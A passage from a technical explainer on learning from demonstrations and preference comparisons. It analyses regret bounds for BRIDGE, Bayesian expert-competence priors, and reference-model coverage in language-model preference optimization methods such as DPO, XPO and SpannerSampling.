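4. It runs both policies, asks the judge which trajectory is better and updates its estimates.

Suppose the features of a robot's movement are speed and smoothness, and the earlier pairs differed mostly in speed. The learner then has a fairly good estimate of the weight on speed, so it picks two policies that differ in smoothness. It also favors policies that visit states with uncertain transitions. Visits in the demonstrations also reduce this uncertainty, so the learner gains less from exploring states that the expert often reached.

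Regret in each round is the average shortfall of the two policies. A learner that compares an excellent policy with a terrible one therefore still incurs high regret.

### The regret bound

Ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem, the main theorem of Macuglia and colleagues states that with high probability

Regret(T) ≲ √(T · log(1 + T/n)) + √(T / (n · γ_min)).

The theorem assumes a demonstrator who is optimal by the judge's standard, so it does not apply if the demonstrator valued speed and the judge values smoothness. It also requires γ_min above zero, which is a condition on the expert's behaviour and does not require the data to cover states the expert avoids.

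The first term comes from summing the learner's uncertainty over all T comparisons. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in the direction it tests, so the squared uncertainties add up to at most order d · log(1 + T·G²/d), where G is the largest difference between the average features of two policies that the learner might compare. G is constant without demonstrations, but inside the ball it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so T·G² scales as T/n.

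The number of demonstrations affects the first term only through a logarithm, and it makes little difference once T is much larger than n. Over a million rounds, having 1,000 demonstrations instead of one lowers this term by 29%. When T is much smaller than n, the term is close to T/√n, so for a fixed number of rounds it goes to zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

### The constants in the radius

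The paper leaves out a large factor when it converts the radius r into the feature distance G. Two policies in the ball are at most 2r apart, so the paper's lemma bounds the difference in their average features by 4√2 · B · r, where B is the maximum length of a feature vector. The main text instead gives 4√2 · B/√n, as if r were 1/√n.

The paper's smallest test environment, StarMDP, has five states, four actions and eight steps. With 100,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the stated bound on G is 0.018B. Using the full radius raises the bound to at least 5.9B, which is useless because feature vectors can be at most 2B apart. The corrected bound drops below 2B only after about a million demonstrations.

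The appendix keeps these constants in a simpler analysis with known transitions, but the final line of the proof omits a factor of √T that appears correctly earlier. This omission leads to the paper's remark that regret could stay constant however long learning continues. With the factor restored, regret grows like √T up to logarithmic factors, as in the main theorem.

The full theorem in the appendix is also weaker than the version in the main text. It has T/√n inside the logarithm where the main text has T/n, apparently because the proof uses r where it should use r², so this difference may be fixable. It also has an extra term of order √T/n^{1/4}. The proof first derives this term with no useful dependence on n, then multiplies it, without justification, by a factor that shrinks as n grows. The claim that regret vanishes with enough demonstrations therefore needs a better proof, at least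 for unknown transitions.

### Playing the clone every round

The simplest alternative is to skip the comparisons and use the clone in every round. If the expert is deterministic, the clone and the expert behave differently in at most a fraction r² of episodes, where r² is of order 1/n. The clone's total regret is therefore of order T/n. For stochastic experts, the earlier general high-probability bound gives only T/√n.

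The next table takes the main theorem at face value, with γ_min = 0.1 and all constants ignored.

| Demonstrations n | Rounds T | BRIDGE | Clone of a deterministic expert | Clone, general bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 246 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 3,351 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.3 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 86 | 1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,180 | 100 | 10,000 |

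With a deterministic expert, the preference stage improves the guarantee only when T exceeds roughly n² · log(1 + T/n). That takes about 85,000 rounds with 100 demonstrations, 10 million with 1,000 and 1.2 billion with 10,000. BRIDGE's guarantee becomes better than the general bound for the clone much sooner, after about 175 rounds with 100 demonstrations and 2,800 with 10,000. But T/n is the fairer comparison, because Macuglia and colleagues derive their explicit radius for deterministic policies.

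Restoring the constants delays the crossover further. For example, the crossover moves from about 10 million rounds to about 18 billion with 1,000 demonstrations in a problem that has five states, four actions, nine features, known transitions and rewards between −1 and 1.

These comparisons are between upper bounds, so they show which method has the stronger guarantee, not which performs better. BRIDGE also has a stronger guarantee than its theorem states. With a deterministic expert and known transitions, any policy in the ball differs from the clone in at most a fraction r² of episodes, and so does the expert. The policy therefore differs from the expert in at most a fraction 2r² of episodes. This means BRIDGE's regret is at most twice the bound for the clone, whichever pairs it compares.

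The ten-state example shows why the preference stage adds so little when the expert is perfect. Fifty demonstrations have about a 95% chance of including all ten starting states, in which case the clone makes no mistakes. The ball still contains all 1,024 policies after those fifty demonstrations. BRIDGE begins to narrow the search only after about 220, when the ball excludes its first policy, and by then the clone is almost certainly the best policy already.

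### BRIDGE in experiments

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE with far fewer demonstrations than the theorem requires. They used 2 in StarMDP, 10 in a four-by-four grid, 20 for a simulated two-jointed arm and 30 for a simulated four-legged robot. In all four environments, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than both the clone and a method that learns only from comparisons.

These experiments, however, measured regret differently from the theorem. After each round, they recorded how far the policy that currently looked best fell short of the expert, not the shortfall of the two policies the learner had just compared. The results show that comparisons helped BRIDGE find a better policy than the clone, but not that the improvement outweighed the performance lost while exploring.

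The radius cannot have come from the theorem either. In StarMDP, the theorem's ball excludes nothing until about 110,000 demonstrations. On the grid, its radius with 1,000 demonstrations is over 30, although no distance can exceed 1. In a separate test on the arm with different radii, a large radius made BRIDGE perform much like the purely online method, while a very small one excluded the good policies and left BRIDGE with regret it could not eliminate. A user therefore has to choose the radius without knowing where the best policy lies.

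The robot experiments simplify the method in other ways. The space of possible policies is infinite, so the candidates are copies of the clone with small or large amounts of noise added to their parameters. BRIDGE filters them by feature distance because the Hellinger distance would be hard to compute. In each round, the simulated judge compares ten pairs of trajectories and always prefers the one with the higher true reward. The purely online method searches a wider set that also includes policies derived from the demonstrations, which makes it a stronger baseline than a learner that starts from scratch.

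On the grid, they also replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones. The table shows the percentage of candidate policies that remained in the ball.

| Demonstrations | Expert only | 10% random actions | 20% random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 40 | 58.5 | 80.4 | 95.3 |
| 80 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 |

With clean demonstrations, the ball keeps shrinking as demonstrations are added. With 10% noise, going from 80 demonstrations to 1,000 makes almost no difference, and with 20% noise the ball excludes very little however many demonstrations are used. Episodes on the grid last ten steps, so at 20% noise only about one demonstration in nine is uncorrupted. The table gives the size of the ball but does not show whether the best policy was still in it.

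The choice of features also mattered a great deal. On the arm, both BRIDGE and the online method learned much faster with features that imitated the true reward. General-purpose features, such as the average state and action, could not represent the reward's penalty for harsh movements, so the learner could not distinguish two policies that differed only in harshness, no matter how many comparisons it received.

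### Demonstrations as a prior

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible environment, whereas a ball only includes or excludes policies. These probabilities are called the prior before learning begins and the posterior after new evidence. *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations to build the prior. The setting is a bandit, a one-step problem with K actions whose average rewards are unknown. The learner receives noisy numerical rewards rather than preferences, and the demonstrations also include rewards. The paper's main contribution here is a model of how competent the expert is.

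The model has two parameters. Knowledgeability, λ, determines how accurately the expert knows the average rewards. The expert's estimate of each one has a random error with standard deviation 1/λ. Deliberateness, β, determines how consistently the expert acts on those estimates:

P(expert chooses a) ∝ exp(β · expert's estimate of a's reward)

At β = 0, the expert chooses at random. When β is large, it almost always takes the action it believes is best, though that belief may be wrong.

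Suppose one of two buttons has an average reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner does not know which is which. An expert with perfect knowledge and β = 2 presses the better one 88% of the time. Each recorded press of a button multiplies the odds that it is the better one by e² ≈ 7.4. If the expert presses the left button four times and the right once, the odds that the left is better are e⁶, or about 400 to 1, even before the learner looks at the recorded rewards.

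After building the prior, the learner uses Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method. In each round it draws one possible environment from its posterior, takes the action that would be best there, observes the reward and updates the posterior. The probability that it takes an action therefore equals the probability that the action is best, given the evidence so far. Hao and colleagues use the name "informed Thompson sampling" for the version with the expert model.

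A baseline learner used the same data but assumed the expert acted at random, so it learned from the recorded rewards and ignored what the expert's choices implied about the alternatives. It reduced regret only marginally compared with having no demonstrations, while the informed version reduced it substantially.

### The value of a competent expert

The regret bound of Hao and colleagues uses a set U of actions that contains the best one with probability at least 1 − ε. Regret, averaged over the environments in the prior, is at most

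√(T · m · (log m + ε · log(K/ε))) + C · T · ε,

where m is the average size of U and C is the average gap between the best and worst actions. The algorithm never needs to know U. For the proof, they take it to be the set of actions that appear in the demonstrations at least once.

With 100 actions, 10,000 rounds and no demonstrations, the corresponding bound is √(TK · log K) ≈ 2,146. Suppose the demonstrations narrow the choice to five actions on average, and C is 6.1, its bound when the average rewards are independent standard normal draws:

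| Chance that the best action is missing | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 345 |
| 1% | 899 |
| 10% | 6,409 |

In the last row, the risk of missing the best action outweighs the benefit of a shorter list. Thompson sampling still satisfies the ordinary bound, so the demonstrations don't improve the guarantee.

The main theorem gives m and ε in terms of the expert's competence. With perfect knowledge, β = 10,000 and 100 demonstrations, m is about 1.2, ε is about 0.0003 and the complete bound is about 76, which is 28 times lower than without demonstrations. But such an expert is extremely unlikely to choose an action more than 0.001 worse than the best one. Copying the expert's most common choice would therefore lose at most about 10 over the 10,000 rounds, so imitation again has the stronger guarantee.

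The theorem is of little use for experts of more ordinary competence. One of its terms makes sense only if K · log(Tβ)/β is below 1, which in this example requires β to be above about 1,660. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for an expert with β = 100, even though such an expert would already choose very well among actions whose rewards typically differ by several tenths.

Limited knowledge weakens the bound by multiplying the number of demonstrations needed by exp(β · √(2 log(TK)) / λ). With β = 10,000 and perfect knowledge, about 56 demonstrations bring the expert-dependent part of ε down to one in 10,000. With the same β and λ = 10,000, the theorem requires about 12,000 demonstrations, although such an expert misjudges each reward by only about 0.0001. Doubling β alone then raises the number to 1.7 million. The formula is very pessimistic, but the direction of the effect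 is right, because a deliberate expert with a mistaken belief keeps avoiding the best action, while a careless one sometimes tries it by accident.

### Comparisons from an imperfect rater

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two parameters to preferences. The learner starts with recorded comparisons instead of demonstrations. The rater who made these comparisons has an imperfect estimate of the true reward weights and follows the Bradley–Terry model, except that β multiplies the gap between the two estimated rewards.

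The learner combines these judgements into a prior over the reward weights. It can also treat the recorded trajectories themselves as evidence about these weights, since a competent policy is more likely to produce good trajectories. It uses the observed transitions to form a separate prior over how the environment behaves.

The algorithm is designed to find a good final policy rather than to keep regret low. In each episode, it draws two environments, each with its own rewards and transitions, from the posterior. It computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and requests a preference between the two trajectories. After K episodes, it returns the best policy for the most probable environment.

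The bound depends on how good a policy the learner could have extracted from the recorded comparisons alone. Suppose that policy is within ε of the best, except with probability δ₂. Agnihotri and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 3δ₁, the final shortfall is at most

√( [10δ₂S²AH³ · log(2KSA/δ₁) + 3SAH²ε²] / [2K · (1 + log(SAH/δ₁)) − log(SAH/δ₁)] ).

Suppose there are five states, four actions and eight steps, δ₁ is 5%, and the recorded data are excellent, with ε = 0.1 and δ₂ = 0.0001. The bound is then 0.20 after 1,000 new comparisons and 0.07 after 10,000. A learner that skipped the online stage and used the policy from the recorded data would have an expected shortfall of at most 0.101, so the online stage improves the guarantee only after about 4,400 comparisons. Worse recorded data can raise or lower that threshold. If ε rises to 1, the threshold falls to about 250 comparisons.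 If δ₂ rises to 0.01 instead, the bound after 1,000 comparisons is 2.0 out of a possible 8. The expected shortfall without the online stage is then at most about 0.18, and the online stage needs about 160,000 comparisons to improve on that.

They report that their practical version outperformed existing methods in simulated control tasks and image generation. Giving the learner information about the rater's competence reduced the final shortfall substantially, and the reduction was larger for better raters.

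### Trusting a poor expert

All three methods rely on an assumption about the expert, and if it is wrong, more data can make the learner worse. In the ten-state example, suppose the demonstrator always presses the wrong button in one state and the right one in the other nine. The best policy differs from the demonstrator in 10% of episodes. With 1,000 demonstrations, BRIDGE's ball contains 56 policies, including the best one, so the learner can find it through comparisons. Beyond about 2,200 demonstrations, the ball contains only the clone. The learner never tests the best policy, so it loses 0.1 per round on average for as long as it runs.

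Bayesian learners do not rule anything out completely, but they can take so long to recover that they might as well have. In the earlier example of two buttons with rewards of 1 and 0, a rater might have preferred the worse button in every recorded comparison. If the learner assumes that the rater has perfect knowledge and β = 2, each judgement multiplies the odds against the better button by 7.4. The learner then draws two environments and compares the best policy for each, following the algorithm of Agnihotri and colleagues. If the same button is best in both environments, the comparison provides no information.

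After five mistaken judgements, the odds against the better button are about 22,000 to 1, and the learner needs about 11,000 episodes on average before it compares the two buttons. After ten, it needs about 240 million. Recovery time grows exponentially with the number of mistaken judgements. A version that redraws until the two policies differ would avoid this delay, but would still need enough new judgements to outweigh the old ones.

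In the setting of Hao and colleagues, the recorded rewards provide some protection. If the expert keeps choosing a button that earns nothing, the rewards show that the choice is bad, which demonstrations without rewards would not.

A learner can also protect itself by allowing that the expert may be mistaken. Suppose λ = 1 and the expert always presses the button it believes is better. With these two buttons, its belief has a 24% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, it makes the same mistake in every demonstration, so the odds in favour of its choice should be about 3.2 to 1 whether it demonstrates once or a thousand times.

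Both papers, however, write the prior as a product with one factor for each recorded choice or judgement. This treats the errors as independent, which is correct for a thousand experts with separate misconceptions but not for one expert who made every recording. Under this assumption, ten identical choices give odds of about 100,000 to 1 in favour of the chosen button. If the learner models the shared error correctly, it still gives the other button a probability of 24%. Two draws from its posterior then differ in about one episode in three, so new comparisons can correct the expert's mistake however often the expert repeated it.

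## Coverage of the reference model in language-model preference learning

Language-model training usually uses demonstrations only to fine-tune the model that serves as the reference policy, which is simpler than how BRIDGE or a Bayesian method uses them. Some algorithms need more preference judgements when the reference gives less probability to good responses. Others need few judgements whatever the reference, but they need more computation when its coverage of good responses is poor.

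### The one-step model and its optimum

With each response y to a prompt x as a single action, the learner looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = average reward r(x, y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β is the λ of the earlier penalised objective. As before, the best policy reweights the reference. To prove this, define

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π⋆/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into J leaves

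J(π) = average of β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π⋆. So π⋆ is the optimum, and any other policy π has an objective value lower by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π⋆).

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the optimal policy π⋆ gives a response at most exp(R_max/β) times its probability under π_ref. This bounds the coverage ratio, which here means the largest value of π⋆/π_ref.

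### Moving the reference

Suppose one response to a prompt earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the rewarded response by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000.

| Good response under the reference | Under the optimum | Coverage ratio | Shortfall of the unchanged reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.2% | 21,600 | 0.002 |
| 0.01% | 69% | 6,900 | 0.12 |
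| 0.1% | 96% | 960 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 99.6% | 100 | 0.53 |

If fine-tuning on demonstrations raises the probability of the good response from one in a million to 1%, its probability under the optimum rises from about 2% to over 99%.

However, changing the reference also changes the target, so regrets against different references are not comparable. With the first reference, a learner that does nothing falls short by 0.002. A policy that always gives the good response falls short by 0.38, because it gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.1 × log(1,000,000) ≈ 1.38. With the 1% reference, the ranking reverses. Doing nothing falls short by 0.53, and always giving the good response falls short by 0.0005.

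Comparing the two references fairly requires a β at which both optimal policies favour the good response. At β = 0.05, both policies give it more than 99% of the time, and the coverage ratio is about a million for the first reference and 100 for the second.

### Waiting for a good response by chance

Online DPO fits a policy to all the comparisons so far, draws two new responses from that policy and asks the judge to compare them. Theorists call its exploration passive because it does nothing to encourage unusual responses. In the example, a learner that keeps sampling from the reference model needs about 500,000 rounds to find the good response if that response has a probability of one in a million under the reference, and about 50 rounds if the probability is 1%.

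*Exploratory Preference Optimization* proves that online DPO cannot always avoid such waits. For any β below about 0.18, there is a problem with two responses in which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short by at least 1/8. That is less than two rounds at β = 0.1, about 260 at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The smaller values are realistic, since InstructGPT worked best with β around 0.01 to 0.02, as Li and Yan (2025) note in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*.

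Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, state the limit in terms of coverage. For a fixed error and number of features, passive online DPO needs at least order

min{coverage ratio, exp(R_max/β)}

graded responses. They add that a number polynomial in the coverage ratio is also enough.

### A bonus for untested responses

The algorithm in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, XPO, changes the DPO loss by one term. In each round, it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference, and the judge compares them. It then minimises the usual DPO loss plus

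α · Σ log π(ỹ) over all the reference responses ỹ drawn so far,

where α sets the strength of the bonus. The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference typically gives.

The bonus is a form of optimism. Every policy π is the optimum for some reward, namely β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. If π gives little probability to the reference's usual responses, this implied reward must be much higher on other responses. The bonus therefore favours policies whose implied reward allows a large improvement over the reference.

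Suppose the reference gives an ordinary response 99.9% of the time and a rare response 0.1% of the time, and the data so far only compare the ordinary response with itself. The rare response's reward might be 1 higher than the ordinary one's or equal to it, and the data fit both possibilities equally well. At β = 0.1, the corresponding policy gives the ordinary response 4% of the time if the rare response's reward is higher and 99.9% of the time if the rewards are equal. The bonus leads the learner to choose the first policy, so in the next round it tries the rare response with probability 96%. Passive sampling would take about 500 rounds to try it.

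XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, the best coverage that any distribution could achieve, which is at most 2 in this example however poor the reference is. Foster and colleagues work out what this means for linear softmax policies,

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β),

where φ lists d features of a response and θ their weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, XPO needs about d²/ε² graded responses for an error of ε, whatever the reference covers. With ten features and ε = 0.05, that is 40,000.

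The saving comes from the features, because a grade for one response is informative about other responses that share its features. On the blind lock, each sequence needs its own feature, so d is over a million and the bound doesn't help.

When XPO learns from comparisons instead of numerical rewards, its bound on the shortfall also contains e^(2R_max), so the number of comparisons the bound requires contains a factor of e^(4R_max). That factor is about 55 when R_max = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁷ when R_max = 10.

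### Choosing what to compare with

Li and Yan show that part of this exponential dependence is real. They construct a problem with three responses whose rewards are R_max, R_max − 2 and 0, where the reference almost always gives the response with reward 0. If a learner draws its second response from the reference, as XPO does, both good responses win nearly every comparison and the learner cannot rank them. With R_max = 10 and a reference that gives each good response a probability of one in 20,000, the learner can remain suboptimal for 11,000 rounds. The proof guarantees only a shortfall of 0.01 with probability 1/64, so it establishes how the delay grows but provides little information about typical performance.

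Drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail when the optimism bonus directs exploration toward the wrong responses. Li and Yan analyse VPO, a related method whose bonus measures rewards relative to a fixed comparison policy. In their example, one response has reward 1, two have reward 0, and the reference model produces each with probability 1/3. There is a 44% chance that the first two draws miss the best response. If the comparison policy favours the best response, VPO then treats the other two as uncertain and keeps comparing them with each other. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that its shortfall stays above 1/2 for about 11,000 rounds. Sampling from the unchanged reference would produce the best response in a third of draws.

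Their own method compares responses from its two most recent policies and measures optimism relative to the latest one. Apart from factors polynomial in R_max and the number of responses, regret over T rounds grows like

κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)).

Here κ limits how much less likely a clearly preferred response can be than a worse one under the reference model. At β = 0.1, reducing κ from a million to 100 lowers κ^β only from 4.0 to 1.6, so better demonstrations barely change the guarantee. However, the analysis covers a single prompt, and text has too many possible responses for the bound to be useful.

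Chen and colleagues also remove the exponential factor by periodically replacing the opponent with a better policy. Even comparisons with a weak opponent let the learner find a policy whose reward is a constant amount more than the opponent's. After about R_max replacements, the opponent is close enough to the best policy for comparisons to be informative. A gap in win probability then implies a reward gap at most 20R_max times as large, instead of exponentially larger.

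The regret bound depends on coverage through the term βT · KL(best policy ‖ reference), which is logarithmic in the probability of a good response. Raising that probability from one in a million to 1% lowers the KL from 13.8 to 4.6. β is also chosen small enough to make the whole term minor, so the demonstrations again do little to reduce the amount of feedback needed.

In their experiments, the choice of exploration method made little difference on held-out prompts. After three rounds, the win rates were 72.4% for passive DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for their method. The gaps were larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the win rates were 36.1%, 38.2% and 40.1%, although the models trained with the two exploratory methods gave slightly longer answers.

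### Why computation still depends on coverage

A learner can draw many responses from a model and ask for grades on only a few. Foster and colleagues therefore count the responses drawn and the grades requested separately. In their setting, the learner can sample from the reference model or, in a more permissive version, from any linear softmax policy π_θ. The learner sees the features of a response only after drawing it.

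They prove that every algorithm in this model pays for poor coverage in draws. With rewards of at most 1 and Y possible responses, a learner that reliably finds a good policy must either request at least Y/8 grades or draw at least order

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}

responses, where C is the largest coverage ratio the problem allows. The first alternative amounts to grading a large share of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text.

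The proof uses a problem with one good response hidden among many. The reference model nearly always gives a null response with a reward of 0 and rarely gives the hidden one. The hidden response's feature vector is an unknown direction θ⋆ in d dimensions, and every other response has a feature vector of zero. Sampling from π_θ instead of the reference multiplies the odds of the hidden response by exp(⟨θ, θ⋆⟩/β). This helps only if θ points roughly towards θ⋆, and the learner has no information about that direction until it draws the hidden response.

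With β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, a typical random direction has an inner product of about 0.01 with θ⋆ and changes the odds by about 25%, while the correct direction multiplies them by 485 million. The probability that a random guess raises the odds by even a factor of e is at most exp(−β²d/2), or one in 22,000. If the reference gives the hidden response with that same probability, the learner needs on the order of 22,000 draws whether it guesses directions or samples from the reference. A single grade is then enough to confirm the answer.

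Their informal summary gives the lower bound as min{coverage ratio, exp(R_max/β)}, but the formal theorem has half that exponent. The theorem therefore applies to coverage ratios only up to exp(R_max/(2β)), the square root of their ceiling.

The learner in this proof also has no demonstrations. A single demonstration of the hidden response would reveal θ⋆ and end the search. If engineers use demonstrations only to fine-tune the reference model and then discard them, the learner benefits only from the increase in the probability that the reference model assigns to the hidden response.

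### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues then give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose feedback cost does not depend on coverage and whose number of draws is polynomial in the coverage ratio. It works in two phases:

1. For each prompt, the learner draws many pairs of responses from the reference and computes the difference between their features. If earlier graded pairs already cover that direction, it discards the pair without asking for grades. Otherwise, it requests both grades and stores the pair.
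2. The learner fits a reward to the stored grades. It draws responses from the reference and accepts each one with a probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/β), treating directions not covered in the first phase as if they earned nothing extra. It grades the accepted responses and refits the reward.

There are only d independent directions, so the first phase soon runs out of pairs worth grading, however many it draws. The stored pairs, called a spanner, keep the estimated rewards accurate in the directions that the optimum uses. This keeps the number of draws per accepted response in the second phase close to the coverage ratio.

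Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs

R_max² · d² / (β · min{ε, β}) graded responses,

and its number of draws is at most the coverage ratio times R_max²/β² times the square of that number. With R_max = 1, ten features and β = ε = 0.05, it needs about 40,000 grades. The bound on draws is 6 × 10¹¹ times the coverage ratio, which is far too loose to predict a training budget. For errors below β, the feedback cost grows like 1/ε instead of XPO's 1/ε². With comparisons instead of numerical rewards, a factor exponential in R_max returns.

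The final policy draws candidate answers from the reference model and uses an estimated reward and the acceptance rule to choose one. Each answer given to a user therefore takes about as many draws as the coverage ratio, just as in training. Fine-tuning that lowers the ratio from a million to 100 reduces the number of draws per answer by a factor of about 10,000.

### Why a better training loss is not enough

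XPO explores by training a policy on a modified loss and sampling from it. Foster and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a better loss cannot match SpannerSampling without its filtering. They call an algorithm proper if every response it submits for grading comes directly from some linear softmax policy. SpannerSampling needs an amount of feedback polynomial in d and 1/β and runs in time polynomial in d and exp(1/β). No proper algorithm can achieve both under the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems.

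The proof encodes a hard logic problem as a prompt. The responses correspond to clauses of a formula, and the policy weights θ correspond to true-or-false assignments. Almost every policy gives a useless null response nearly all the time. The exceptions are policies whose weights satisfy many clauses at once, and finding such weights is the hard problem. A proper algorithm wastes its grades on null responses. SpannerSampling also draws them, but it uses their features to identify them as uninformative and discards them ungraded.

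This also means that, if the conjecture holds, XPO has no efficient implementation in general for linear softmax policies. Its loss is not convex and so may be hard to minimise, but this worst-case result does not predict how hard that is for a particular language model.

### One token at a time

Suppose a response consists of 20 binary choices, one per token, each right choice earns a reward of 1/20, and the reference model chooses at random. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy makes each choice correctly 99.3% of the time, which is 1.99 times the reference model's probability. These ratios multiply across tokens, so the optimal policy is about 917,000 times as likely as the reference model to produce the fully correct response.

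Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose number of draws is polynomial in the largest token-level ratio instead. It learns the last token first and works backwards, restarting from partial responses, much like the learner that solves the visible lock from the end. A step can also be a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof, because the bounds do not depend on vocabulary size.

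The extra assumption is that the optimum is a linear softmax policy at every token, so known features must capture the value of every possible next token, up to a constant for each prefix. Linear rewards for whole responses don't guarantee this, but it holds when the 20 choices earn separate rewards. On the blind lock, it would require features that distinguish a correct beginning from every incorrect one, so d would again be exponential. The algorithm cannot avoid the search there, although each token-level ratio is only 2.

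### Offline methods need broader coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares offline DPO, which trains only on stored comparisons and never samples from the policy during training, with a method that fits a reward model to the same comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning. The second method is online only in that it samples from its current policy to compute the penalty, and it collects no new human judgements.

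They prove that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the reference has to cover every possible policy. Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference never gives the third. Suppose the first two have equal rewards and β = 0.1. A policy can understate both rewards by 0.05 and still get their difference right. It then gives each of these responses 61% of its optimal probability and puts the remaining 39% on the third. The mistake cannot be detected from the stored comparisons, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

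If the reference instead gives the third response a probability of one in a million, the divergence is finite. But a probability of 39% for that response still implies a reward about 1.3 higher than the others, which is impossible if the reward model's outputs must lie between 0 and 1. If the online method uses such a reward model and computes the penalty on its own samples, it gives the response at most 22,000 times the reference probability, or 2.2%.

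In general, Song and colleagues bound DPO's shortfall by order C_global · √e, where e is the mean squared error of its implied rewards on reference responses. For text, C_global is at least the number of possible responses. The online method's coefficient covers only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The method's proof uses the probability ratio to the reference only for the optimum and the trained policy, and neither ratio can exceed exp(1/β) when rewards span a range of 1. Even then, at β = 0.1, guaranteeing a shortfall of 0.1 would take a typical reward error of about 0.000005.

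The proposed remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, ungraded responses. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49. It still performed worse than standard reinforcement learning with a reward model.

Coverage can also come from shared features. Suppose three responses lie on a line in feature space, with the second halfway between the others, and the reference model produces each with probability 1/3. The data compare only the first two and show that the second is better by 0.05. Under a linear reward model, the third is better than the second by the same amount. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of 19%, 31% and 51%. Both responses in the data become less likely, including the preferred one.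 Song and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why DPO often lowers the probability of both recorded responses. The shift is correct in this example, but it would be a mistake if the features did not reliably link the responses.

A second round of judgements can greatly reduce the cost of coverage. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, first collect enough feedback on reference responses to estimate every reward to within about β. An error of that size changes exp(r/β) by at most a factor of e, so the policy trained on these estimates already covers the optimum well. The learner then collects the rest of its feedback from that policy. The total is about

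D²/β² + 1/(βε),

where D² is the largest ratio between two candidate rewards' squared disagreement on one response and their average squared disagreement under the reference. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, this is 20,000 graded responses. If the reference covers only policies near it, with a ratio of C = 100, the bound of Zhao and colleagues becomes C/(βε), or a million. Comparisons add a factor exponential in the reward range to both.

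### What demonstrations save

The table compares the two references at β = 0.05, where both targets favour the good response. The entries for XPO and SpannerSampling ignore constants and assume numerical rewards, ten features and ε = 0.05.

| Cost | Good response at one in a million | At 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sampling, rounds until it appears | 500,000 | 50 |
| XPO, bound on graded responses | 40,000 | 40,000 |
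| SpannerSampling, bound on graded responses | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| SpannerSampling, draws per answer after training | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Demonstrations reduce both the feedback and the computation a passive learner needs. They do not change XPO's guarantee on feedback, and they reduce only computation for SpannerSampling. Once fine-tuning has raised the probability of the good response to 1%, these bounds no longer give a reason to prefer deliberate exploration, at least on a problem this simple.

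With the token-level algorithm, the saving depends on where the low probability comes from. If a single token has a probability of one in a million, raising it to 1% lowers the token-level ratio from a million to 100. If the low probability comes from 20 tokens that each have a probability of 1/2, the ratio is already 2, and raising their combined probability to 1% by improving each token equally lowers the ratio only to 1.26.

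Fine-tuning on demonstrations can weaken the guarantee for offline DPO, because making some responses more likely makes others less likely, and global coverage depends on the least likely response. Demonstrations help offline DPO only if they make good responses more likely without making the rest much less likely.

Something must also give the reference model its 1% chance of producing the good response. If a demonstrator gives that response 1% of the time, 300 demonstrations for the prompt have a 95% chance of including it. A model that only imitated the demonstrator would succeed just 1% of the time, but a judge could find the good response by grading the 300 demonstrations, without any preference training. Preference training is more useful for prompts that nobody has demonstrated, provided that fine-tuning makes good responses more likely on those prompts too. The theorems do not guarantee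 this, because they take the reference model as given.

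## Which assumptions hold for language models

Most of the theorems assume that the learner knows nothing before its first demonstration and that it copies an expert whom the judge would approve of. Neither assumption holds for a language model in training, and some of the differences help it.

| Assumption in the theory | Status for language models |
|---|---|
| The learner must discover the transitions | False for a single response, true with users or tools |
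| The expert visits no state extremely rarely | Fails |
| There are few enough states to count | Fails |
| Rewards are linear in fixed, known features | Idealisation, largely untested |
| The judge would rate the expert as nearly optimal | Fails in measured cases |
| Without demonstrations, the learner starts from nothing | Fails |
| Cloning preserves coverage | Depends on the demonstrations |

### Known transitions and rare states

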